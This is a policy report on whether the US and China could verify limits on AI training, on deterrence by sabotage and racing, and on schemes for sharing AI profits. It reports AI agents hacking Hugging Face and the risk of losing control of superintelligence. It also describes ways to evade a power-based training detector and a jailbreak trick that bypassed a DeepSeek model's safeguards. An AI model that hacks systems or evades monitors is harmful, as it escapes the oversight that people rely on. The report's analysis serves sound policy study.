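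Scher and his co-authors concede that governments lack the political will for their treaty, and suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. But waiting could make an agreement more intrusive. Their draft concentrates on training because they assumed countries would stop before anyone had built an AI that could automate much of AI research. After that, they warn, an agreement would also have to control how people run existing models. According to the employees' letter, leading companies already believe they could be close to automating AI research.

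Any of these limits would need terms for withdrawal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points to the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons, which had a 15-year term and let either side leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. Six months was a short time in a missile race, but it is about as long as the gap between the best American and Chinese AI models. A country that trained in secret during its notice period could therefore gain a great deal.

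### What a country would need to check

To enforce a limit on training, each country would need to know whether the other's declared data centres are being used as their owners say, and whether it has undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence: security features built into chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, so a country would have to defeat all six to cheat. They treat satellite images as a useful supplement.

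| Method | What exists now | What still needs development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip records | Sales data and estimates of who owns most chips | A complete register, and remote checks of location |
| Inspections | Experience from nuclear and chemical treaties | Ways to inspect computing without exposing secrets |
| Satellites and power data | Detection of most large sites | Detection of small or disguised sites |
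| Devices on or near chips | Security features on some leading chips | Tested network taps, sensors and a neutral data centre |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | All three, though their reliability is uncertain | Protection for people who report their own government |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, judges that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules on AI weapons would remain hard to verify even then, because armies will not let rivals examine the weapons closely.

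### Chip records

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count, because only a few companies can make the best ones. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them, three firms supply their high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML builds the most advanced chipmaking machines. An agreement could require each new chip to be tracked from the factory to a registered data centre. China would also have to open the factories that make Huawei's chips to inspection.

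Existing chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but about a million would still be unaccounted for. Unlike nuclear material, chips give off no radiation for border guards to detect.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method that could help check a chip's location remotely. Trusted servers send messages to the chip and time its replies. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because the network may be congested, and a smuggler can avoid the check by keeping the chip offline. The United States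 could test the method on its own chip exports before anyone relied on it for a treaty.

### Inspections

Inspectors can count chips, look for hidden equipment and ask to see records. They cannot visit every building, and a developer can now split a training run among many small sites that exchange results over the internet. But each additional site gives inspectors another chance to find part of the project.

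Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, worked out the odds for the United States. To finish a run of 10²⁶ operations within two years, a cheat using groups of 16 H100s would need about 130 sites. Each would draw around 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 homes, so the cheat would hide it in a business that uses at least five times as much. About 235,000 American sites are large enough. If inspectors pick sites at random, the chance that they miss the whole network after n visits is roughly

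(1 − 130 / 235,000)ⁿ

This falls to 5 percent after about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year. The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so 2,700 is manageable.

A smaller training run is harder to catch because it needs fewer sites. For a run of 10²⁵ operations, a cheater would need only 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year.

Parshall assumes that electricity records are honest and that inspectors always recognise hidden chips when they visit. Those assumptions suit a government searching for a rogue company, but a government hiding its own project could falsify the records or put the chips on a military base. The United States and China would each need the right to demand access to a suspicious site at short notice, and both would resist inspections of bases that hold other secrets. Harack and colleagues recommend that countries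 start keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors can enter the centres later.

### The power drawn by 100,000 chips

Suppose satellite images show a new data centre that might hold 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Parshall's figures give an estimate of its power use:

1. A server with eight B200s has a rating of about 14.3 kilowatts, or 1.79 kilowatts per chip. This includes the server's other processors, memory and fans.
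2. Busy servers draw about 80 percent of their rating, so each chip accounts for 1.43 kilowatts.
3. Cooling adds at least 30 percent. Parshall uses 60 percent for small hidden sites, and a large modern data centre probably needs less. The total is between 1.86 and 2.29 kilowatts per chip.
4. For 100,000 chips, that comes to between 186 and 229 megawatts, about as much as 170,000 American homes.

The same method gives these results for other Nvidia chips:

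| 100,000 chips of this type | Power with 30% for cooling | Power with 60% for cooling | Computing power, in H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 133 MW | 163 MW | 100,000 |
| B200 | 186 MW | 229 MW | 225,000 |
| GB200 | 156 MW | 192 MW | about 230,000 |

An outside observer would almost certainly notice this site from its huge cooling plants. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, and this one is about 20 times that size.

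The observer could also estimate how quickly the site could reach the proposed caps. If the B200s ran at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, they would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations a second. They could reach the loosest proposed cap, 10²⁷ operations, in about 65 days, and MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ in just over an hour and a half.

But the observer could not tell whether the site had broken either cap. Answering customers' questions and mining cryptocurrency also take a lot of electricity, and some American mining sites have a capacity of up to 500 megawatts. The amount of power doesn't reveal the type of chip either. At 200 megawatts, with 30 percent for cooling, the building could hold 150,000 H100s or 128,000 GB200s, and the GB200s would have almost twice the computing power. Nothing visible from space would show what model the chips were training or whether anyone had tested it for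 safety.

A power meter at the site could help reveal large-scale AI training. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls rhythmically. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that tracks this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data and wrongly flagged other work 1 percent of the time. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

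They also tried eight ways to fool the detector. The only one that worked was to vary greatly how much work the chips did in each cycle. This hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small experiments, training an equally good model this way also took 93 to 267 percent more computing. These results are promising, but nobody has yet tried the detector on a real data centre with many chips, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could set it off. Using the detector also requires the data centre's owner to let a rival install a meter.

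Smaller sites are much harder to detect from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten find that detection worsens sharply below about 10,000 H100s, and a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with no unusual cooling equipment. Parshall's method can find far smaller sites, but only because it assumes access to the country's own grid data. The United States could already use this method to detect American companies' sites, but could use it in China only if the Chinese government shared its grid data and the US government believed the data.

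### Devices on and around the chips

A rival needs evidence from the machines in a data centre to learn what they are computing. Some leading chips already have "confidential computing", which can prove what program a chip ran while keeping the data secret. New verification features could go further, but they would take years to reach most data centres. Lack of trust is an even bigger obstacle. Nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so China could not be sure that an American chip had no hidden function. China already feared tampering when the United States wanted to test H200 chips on American soil.

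Harack and colleagues therefore see more promise in separate devices attached to the network between chips. These can use older, simpler technology, which both countries could inspect or even manufacture together. A check could work like this:

1. A device in a Chinese data centre computes a short code, a kind of fingerprint, from the model, data and program in use. The fingerprint reveals nothing about them.
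2. Later, the developer sends the originals in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard.
3. The neutral centre computes the fingerprint again. A match proves that the developer has handed over the real files.
4. The centre runs the agreed tests and tells both governments only whether the model passed.

The United States would learn whether the model complied without seeing it, and China could check American models in the same way. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build such devices within months with a focused effort, but installing them everywhere would take longer, and no one has shown that the whole system works. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get round the technical layers until researchers have made much more progress. A neutral centre holding both countries' most valuable models would also be an extraordinary target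 for spies.

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification research a good subject for US-China cooperation because both countries would have to trust the result. A partner could plant a hidden flaw in a jointly designed device, but publishing the design and paying outsiders to find faults would increase the risk of being caught.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

People could start providing evidence immediately. A secret project needs engineers, electricians and technicians, and any of them might talk. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do frontier AI research, so inspectors could interview many of them. Banned research would leave little trace in power use, so people may be the main source of evidence about it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including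 whistleblower programmes, automated code reviews and sting operations.

This evidence will probably be uneven. An American engineer can take a concern to a journalist or a member of Congress, but a Chinese engineer who reported a state project to foreigners could face prison for spying. An American who told Beijing about a classified project would face a similar risk. Baker and colleagues suggest ways to protect whistleblowers from their own states, but governments would have to agree in advance to tolerate them.

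Spy agencies can intercept messages, break into networks and recruit insiders without the other country's permission. But a government that accuses its rival based on secret intelligence may be unable to show its proof without exposing its source. Intelligence therefore works best as a guide to where inspectors should look.

### How certain would each side need to be?

No system will catch every violation. Parshall uses a standard result from the study of inspections to show how much detection is enough. A rational government will cheat only if

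chance of being caught < gain / (gain + penalty)

A 50 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating if the gain from cheating equals the penalty, but the chance must be at least 95 percent if the gain is 19 times the penalty. A government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would consider the gain very large, so those most worried about a race to superintelligence need the strictest verification.

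If the US or China broke the agreement, the most credible penalty would be for the other to stop complying and resume its own training. That penalty works only if the other country discovers the cheating in time to catch up. Parshall's inspections allow two years to find a hidden project, assuming the agreement has slowed progress everywhere. If the cheating country kept improving its AI at today's pace, two years would be far too long.

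This favours starting with a high cap, because a training run large enough to break it needs either a huge data centre that satellites can see or so many small sites that inspectors would soon find one. A low cap, like MIRI's, offers more protection if dangerous abilities appear at smaller scales but is far harder to police. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

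## Would winning or deterrence make a joint plan unnecessary?

A long American lead might largely replace a joint plan if researchers need only a year or two to make advanced AI safe. If they need much longer, no lead anyone expects would be enough. Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects could discourage a bid for dominance, but it could also start a war. National defences are worth building either way, though they cannot stop a rival from losing control of its own AI.

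### The case for winning first

Some American officials and analysts doubt that any large bargain with China is possible. Harding (2026) assessed the May summit in *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He expected China to keep hacking American infrastructure, harassing Taiwan and building up its military, and thought "grand bargains" were unlikely. If he is right, the United States is safer relying on its own strength. Treasury Secretary Bessent similarly calls a technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

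Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, makes the most detailed recent case. It describes two possible versions of 2028. In the better one, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls, curbed distillation and moved 12 to 24 months ahead of China. In the worse one, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic expects several benefits from the longer lead:

- American companies would feel less pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would be less afraid to regulate.
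- American defenders would get each new generation of hacking models first, and could repair their systems before China had anything similar.
- Washington would have more leverage over Beijing, including in talks on AI safety.

Armstrong's race model supports the first of these claims, because a longer lead lets the leader take more precautions. Anthropic also thinks Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model from that year complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with these companies, but the DeepSeek figures come from the US government.

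Control over chips is the main tool for extending the lead. Anthropic executive Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that chips and chipmaking tools were the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

The United States need not abandon safety rules to win the AI race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates want would slow US progress by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. That would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold. A long pause by the United States alone would slow it far more, but most people who favour a pause want China to join it.

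The claim about leverage is weaker. The legal scholar Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that would keep it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. On his view, an American lead helps in negotiations only if Washington is willing to give up some of it. Anthropic's better scenario has the lead still growing in 2028, which would give China little reason to sign.

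### A coalition of democracies

Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out a version of this strategy in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, keep them from its adversaries and build powerful AI first. It would then offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it, until even its adversaries were better off joining than competing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his call for the coalition to achieve "robust military superiority" and his hope for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the advantage democracies had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

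Unlike a purely American victory, the strategy gives other countries a reason to want it to succeed. But the physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that it is fundamentally flawed and against America's own security interests. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects that risks as large as those Amodei describes would not stop at the coalition's borders. It calls for the United Nations to begin work on verification, and for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks to help set testing standards.

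Amodei has since changed his mind about speed. In January 2026, according to The Decoder, he added the condition that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. In September, he called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its own successors, and because OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. The last step of his plan is now to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

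Amodei has changed his mind much less about who should lead in AI. In the September essay, he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making equipment. Two months later, he praised the White House for agreeing to an incident channel with China, but still insisted that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei admitted that slowing AI would eventually require China's cooperation while openly trying to hold China back, which is a fair description of the difficulty. American critics attacked the essay from the other side. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) praises Trump's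 instinct that winning is what counts.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A different proposal would stop either country from winning. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The reasoning has four steps:

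1. A country that alone had superintelligence could invent weapons so quickly that it might overcome even its rivals' nuclear forces.
2. Rivals could not trust a promise to use this power peacefully, and they would also be in danger if the country lost control of its AI. They would therefore see the project as a threat to their survival.
3. They would be able to stop it. Spies could tamper with training, hackers could disable the data centre and, as a last resort, missiles could destroy it.
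4. Each country would expect a bid for dominance to fail, so neither would make one.

MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM with American efforts to halt Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM also does not require the victim to know who sabotaged its project, because the risk of sabotage can deter a government regardless of who is behind it.

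Under the proposal, governments would try to reduce the danger by telling each other what they would not tolerate and agreeing on a ladder of responses, so that a minor cyberattack could serve as a warning before anyone considered missiles. They would also build data centres away from cities to avoid civilian deaths. Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM could begin without a treaty, but that its more stable forms need verification and enforcement. They hope it will hold for some years while countries develop a better system, so even its supporters expect deterrence to lead to a joint plan.

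### Could the threat keep the peace?

A government can only sabotage a project it knows about. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways monitoring could fail. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for an ordinary national cloud service, mistake it for a superintelligence project and attack. Or it might count the chips correctly but miss a new training method that made them far more effective. DeepSeek's R1, which owed much of its success to better methods, surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. Arnold adds that spying to monitor a rival is hard to distinguish from spying to copy it.

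Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They argue that frightened governments would consider sabotage anyway, and that MAIM would at least give them agreed warnings and better information. This is a good argument for preferring MAIM to an uncontrolled race, but a weaker one for preferring it to an agreement, because under an agreement a government that mistakenly suspects cheating can ask for an inspection before it does anything irreversible.

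The threshold for sabotage is also unclear. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, deterrence needs a red line that both sides understand and a credible threat to punish whoever crosses it. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable red line, a nuclear attack. For AI, Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done entirely by AI systems. They also argue that a red line can work without being exact. American generals have hinted that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how devastating the attack would have to be.

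But everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, whereas AI could take over research inside a company gradually and out of sight. A company where AI does 95 percent of the research might look the same from outside as one where it does all of it. There may also be little time to respond. David Abecassis of MIRI fears that recursive self-improvement could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections are that this would take months to years, which would leave time to act.

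The red line would probably affect American companies first, since they have the best models and are already using them to build better ones. If Washington accepted full automation as a reason for sabotage, it would give Beijing a justification for attacking Anthropic or OpenAI. A supporter of MAIM could accept this, because the threat is supposed to restrain both sides, but it is hard to imagine an American president publicly accepting it.

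Critics at RAND, a research institute, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A country would lose its superintelligence project whether it gave the project up or a rival sabotaged it. If the two losses are equal, the country might as well try, because the sabotage could fail.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the losses would not be equal. A country that pressed on would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and would face harsher attacks each time it ignored a warning. It might also switch to a slower, safer research method to avoid the attacks. But harsher attacks make deterrence dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if companies learn to protect their projects well against hackers and spies, the threat will depend on missiles alone, and the situation will become highly unstable.

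MAIM's supporters therefore ask countries not to protect their projects so heavily that a rival thinks they are preparing to seek dominance. But companies need strong security to keep criminals from stealing their models, and Anthropic delayed a training run partly to improve its security. A government would struggle to keep its AI both secure against thieves and open to sabotage by a rival state. MAIM is more convincing as a prediction of what governments might do in a panic than as a system they could safely depend on.

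### National defences

A country can protect itself without trusting its rival, threatening it or even talking to it. With access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security flaws in April 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. Governments could help hospitals and power companies fix flaws in their own systems the same way. They could also screen orders for synthetic DNA and prepare for disease outbreaks. Hendrycks and his co-authors also wanted to keep chips away from terrorists and hostile states. CAIS recommends enforcing export controls more strongly and requiring technology that checks where advanced chips are.

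Anthropic uses "resilience" more broadly, to mean a country's ability to stay politically stable while AI transforms its economy. It treats this as one of four fronts in the competition with China, along with building the best models, using them at home and spreading them abroad. A country in the middle of mass unemployment or a political crisis might make poor use of a technical lead.

These defences also help against threats that come from neither government. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that hacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Fewer software flaws would limit the harm whether the swarm came from the US, China or a criminal gang.

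They are much less useful against a superintelligent system that can find weaknesses faster than people can repair them. A Chinese general also couldn't use them to tell whether an intrusion was an accident. In 2026, IFP, a Washington think tank, published a plan for American preparedness that still recommended using the US-China dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them.

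### The Manhattan Trap

People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually assume that it would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Futerman, of the University of Oxford, argue that if both assumptions are true, which they do not try to show, racing is extremely dangerous.

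One danger of a race is war. If superintelligence could defeat China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a strong reason to attack American data centres before the project succeeded. China might not attack if it did not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The project would be too large for the United States to hide. China might also hold back if it thought it could win, but then the race would be too close for the United States to spare any time for safety. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

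Better security doesn't solve the problem. It would keep China from stealing American research and erasing the US lead, but it would also make an attack more tempting to China.

Loss of control also becomes more likely. Slow progress would rarely produce a decisive advantage, because rivals could copy it or intervene. The advantage would therefore probably come from a sudden leap in ability, which would leave researchers the least time to work out how to control the system.

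Finally, the winner might lose its own democracy. The few people who controlled an AI capable of defeating any foreign army could also use it against Congress and the courts. This is a problem for Amodei's coalition, whose purpose is to defend democracy. To address it, he later set a condition on how democracies may use AI, but somebody would have to enforce that condition on the people who controlled the AI.

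Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race to superintelligence resembles the Stag Hunt more than the Prisoner's Dilemma. They illustrate this with numbers. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better if

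10p > 1 + p

which means that p must be more than 1/9, or about 11 percent. A country could be very suspicious of its rival and still do better by holding back.

The result depends on how much a country thinks it would gain by racing alone. Changing that number and leaving the others the same gives:

| Value of racing while the rival holds back | Chance of the rival holding back needed to justify restraint |
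| --- | --- |
| 2 (Katzke and Futerman's example) | More than 11% |
| 6 | More than 20% |
| 9 | More than 50% |
| 11 | No chance is high enough |

In the last row, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. A government that is confident it could control superintelligence, avoid a war and keep its democracy might see the situation that way. Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about how good victory would be.

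Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a rational government would race. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence if it built one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, building looks safer. But if an agreement could reduce the chance of China building one to below 10 percent, holding back would be the better choice, even though some risk of cheating remained.

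Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their argument applies only to a race for superintelligence. A country can want better chips, wider use of AI and stronger cyber defences without falling into the trap, and much of American policy has goals of this kind. But Beijing may find it hard to tell whether the US is pursuing these goals or superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but that looks doubtful in 2026, when the companies that sell AI to businesses are using the same models and data centres to automate their own research.

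### How much time would a lead buy?

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that every month of lead will matter for safety because a tight race is the greatest danger. But a leader gains time for safety work only by giving up some of its lead. If the United States is 12 months ahead, China will catch up if the United States stops for a year or works at half speed for two.

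Estimates of how much time safety needs vary enormously. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. The MIRI researchers who drafted a treaty to halt superintelligence thought the halt might last decades. The table compares some of these times with possible leads, assuming that the United States spends its whole lead on safety and China keeps going at full speed:

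| American lead | Safety needs 1 year | Safety needs 2 years | Safety needs 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 6 months short | 18 months short | 4.5 years short |
| 12 months | Just enough | 12 months short | 4 years short |
| 24 months | 12 months to spare | Just enough | 3 years short |

The top row is closest to the situation in mid-2026, when the lead was roughly four to eight months. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would match Amodei's estimate of the time needed. Getting that lead would require much tighter export controls and good protection against theft, and all the leading American companies would have to slow down together.

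Even then, any time the United States used for safety would shorten its lead. Anthropic wants a lead so that democracies can set the rules, deter attacks and bargain from strength, all of which require the United States to stay ahead. If it had a 24-month lead and wanted to stay 12 months ahead, it could use only 12 months for safety.

Recursive self-improvement might lengthen the lead, as Amodei once argued. But the leader would gain that time by letting AI build its successors quickly, which Amodei now wants to slow down.

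China would also keep working. Suppose the United States uses its lead well and builds a superintelligence it can control. A year or two later, China could build one that China cannot control. The United States could share its safety methods with China, rely on its own AI for protection, or try to stop the Chinese project. Sharing would need much of the trust that a joint plan needs, and stopping the project would carry the same danger of war as MAIM.

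Someone can reasonably want to win first and bargain later if they think that making AI safe will take a year and that export controls can extend the US lead to two. If they think it will take five years, they should want a bargain while the United States still has a lead to bargain with. Nobody knows which estimate is right, and waiting to find out would delay the work needed to verify an agreement. Harack and colleagues thought that countries would need about five years of serious effort before they could verify compliance with rules on data centres. If Washington starts that work only after its lead has run out, it will have no reliable way to check compliance when it needs an agreement.

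## How could the benefits of AI be shared between countries?

Countries could share AI systems, the resources to build them, or the money the systems make. Money is the safest of these to share with a rival, because it gives the rival a stake in the other country's success without directly helping it build dangerous models. But whoever wins a race could break a promise to share, and nobody has found a reliable way to prevent that.

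One reason to share the benefits of AI is fairness, since people everywhere face some of the risk. Another is that countries can offer a share in exchange for cooperation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that many international agreements, such as the Nagoya Protocol, work as deals. Roughly speaking, that protocol pays countries for access to their genetic resources. Similarly, the United States could offer China part of its gains from AI in return for caution, or the two could pay other countries to follow common safety rules.

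### Access, resources and money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes between sharing access to AI, sharing the resources needed to develop it, and sharing the financial proceeds.

Access means letting people use finished models, for example through a cheap subscription or as open weights. This suits AI companies, which want customers, but price is a barrier. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, which was at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less there, as Netflix and Microsoft do, though people in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price. Even a free model doesn't help the third of the world's population without reliable internet access. Politics is another barrier, since ChatGPT, Gemini and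 Claude were all unavailable in China.

Resources for building AI include compute, data, trained engineers and knowledge of how to train models. With these, a country can build AI for its own languages, farms and clinics, and depend less on foreign companies. But one resource is often of little use without the others. For example, a country needs engineers to make use of chips, and engineers often move abroad. In 2022, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there.

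One option is to share proceeds, meaning a portion of AI companies' profits or of the taxes on them. Recipients can spend the money on whatever they need most, including things unrelated to AI. But someone has to give up the money, and in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of spending 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid.

Markets will spread some of the benefits on their own. People have downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times, in more than 150 countries, and the price of using AI of a given capability keeps falling. The case for deliberate sharing is therefore strongest for things that markets are unlikely to spread widely, such as profits, advanced chips and a say in how companies develop AI.

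The main proposals differ in who would pay, who would decide how to use the benefits, and who could enforce the promise:

| Proposal | Who pays | Who decides | Who enforces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windfall Clause | AI companies with extreme profits | A trust or other body named in a contract | Courts |
| Global fund | Governments, companies and other donors | An independent board | Nobody, if contributions are voluntary |
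| Open Global Investment | Investors, who buy shares | Company boards, under a government's safety rules | Courts and regulators where the company is based |
| Joint laboratory | Member countries | Member countries | Member countries, under a treaty |
| Chips for Peace | Countries that gain most from AI | Members, with recipients helping to write the terms | Members, by cutting off chips and software |

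### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) suggest that AI companies sign a binding contract to give away part of their profits if those profits become extreme, which they generally define as 1 percent of the world's economic output. They found no company that had ever earned that much in a year.

A company would sign while such profits are still unlikely, when the expected cost of the promise is low. In a shorter paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) consider a company with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. If it succeeded, it would owe about $488 billion a year, but they put the expected cost of signing at only about $650 million, around 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. The low expected cost also makes the promise easier to defend in court, because American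 directors must act in their company's interests and courts judge a gift by what the directors could expect when they agreed to it.

The 2020 report's illustrative rates work like income tax bands:

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that band that the company gives away |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Suppose a company that had signed the clause earned that much every quarter for a year:

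1. Its yearly profit would be $261.2 billion.
2. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projected in April that world output would be about $126.3 trillion this year, so the company would earn 0.21 percent of it.
3. It would owe nothing on the first $126.3 billion.
4. It would owe 1 percent of the remaining $134.9 billion, which is $1.35 billion.

That is half a percent of its profit, or about 16 cents for each person in the world. The $65.3 billion is profit after tax, but the clause applies to profit before tax. Nvidia's operating income of $77.5 billion is a rough measure of profit before tax, and using it raises the payment to $1.84 billion.

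So one of the most profitable companies in history would hardly have to pay. The payments become large only when profits are several times higher:

| Yearly profit | Share of world output | Payment | Share of profit given away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $261 billion | 0.21% | $1.35 billion | 0.5% |
| $1.26 trillion | 1% | $11.4 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.53 trillion | 2% | $264 billion | 10% |
| $12.6 trillion | 10% | $2.28 trillion | 18% |

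The rates work best if one company earns most of the profits from AI. A single company that earned 9 percent of world output would owe about $2 trillion, but ten companies that earned 0.9 percent each would owe only about $100 billion in total. The leading AI companies are only months apart, so the second case is quite plausible. Lower thresholds would solve this problem, but fewer companies would sign because it would cost them more.

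The clause leaves open who should get the money. O'Keefe and his co-authors ask whether to divide it equally among countries, divide it equally among people, or give priority to the poorest. They suggest letting people elect some of the decision-makers, or giving international organisations influence over the spending.

A tax would be more democratic than a private contract, but governments mostly spend taxes at home. The 2019 paper argues that a contract can send money abroad, and that this could make countries less hostile to each other as they compete for the benefits of AI. A contract can also start without a new law. A company might still evade it by moving profits to a subsidiary, so the contract would have to cover the whole corporate group.

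### A global fund

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a global fund for AI in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. Public and private donors would contribute money or equipment. The fund would be managed independently and would pay for shared computing, data and testing tools for countries that lack them.

Health funds are a possible model. Dennis and colleagues point to Gavi, through which donors subsidise vaccines for poorer countries. An AI fund could also promise to buy a tool that doesn't exist yet, such as a medical assistant that works well in a language most companies ignore, to give developers a reason to build it.

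Unlike the Windfall Clause, a fund could start work immediately, but donors could stop giving whenever their priorities changed. Dennis and colleagues describe a version that would buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends. Donors would have to pay for the shares first, but the fund would then tend to have the most money when AI companies were doing best, which might also be when AI was replacing the most workers.

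### Open Global Investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes letting people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. In Bostrom (2025), *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, private companies would develop AGI under safety rules set by a government. They would also improve how they govern themselves, encourage investors from many countries, and get protection against any government seizing the shares.

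Bostrom calls open global investment "basically the status quo", or at least something today's world partly resembles, and says he doesn't hold the idea with great conviction. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* summarises his main argument that the plan would be robust because it relies on property rights. Courts and companies have far more experience with those than with any newly designed institution.

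Owning shares in AI companies could be worth much more to a country than the Windfall Clause. A country that owned 1 percent of the Nvidia-like company above would have a claim on $2.6 billion of the company's yearly profit, almost twice what the clause would provide for the whole world.

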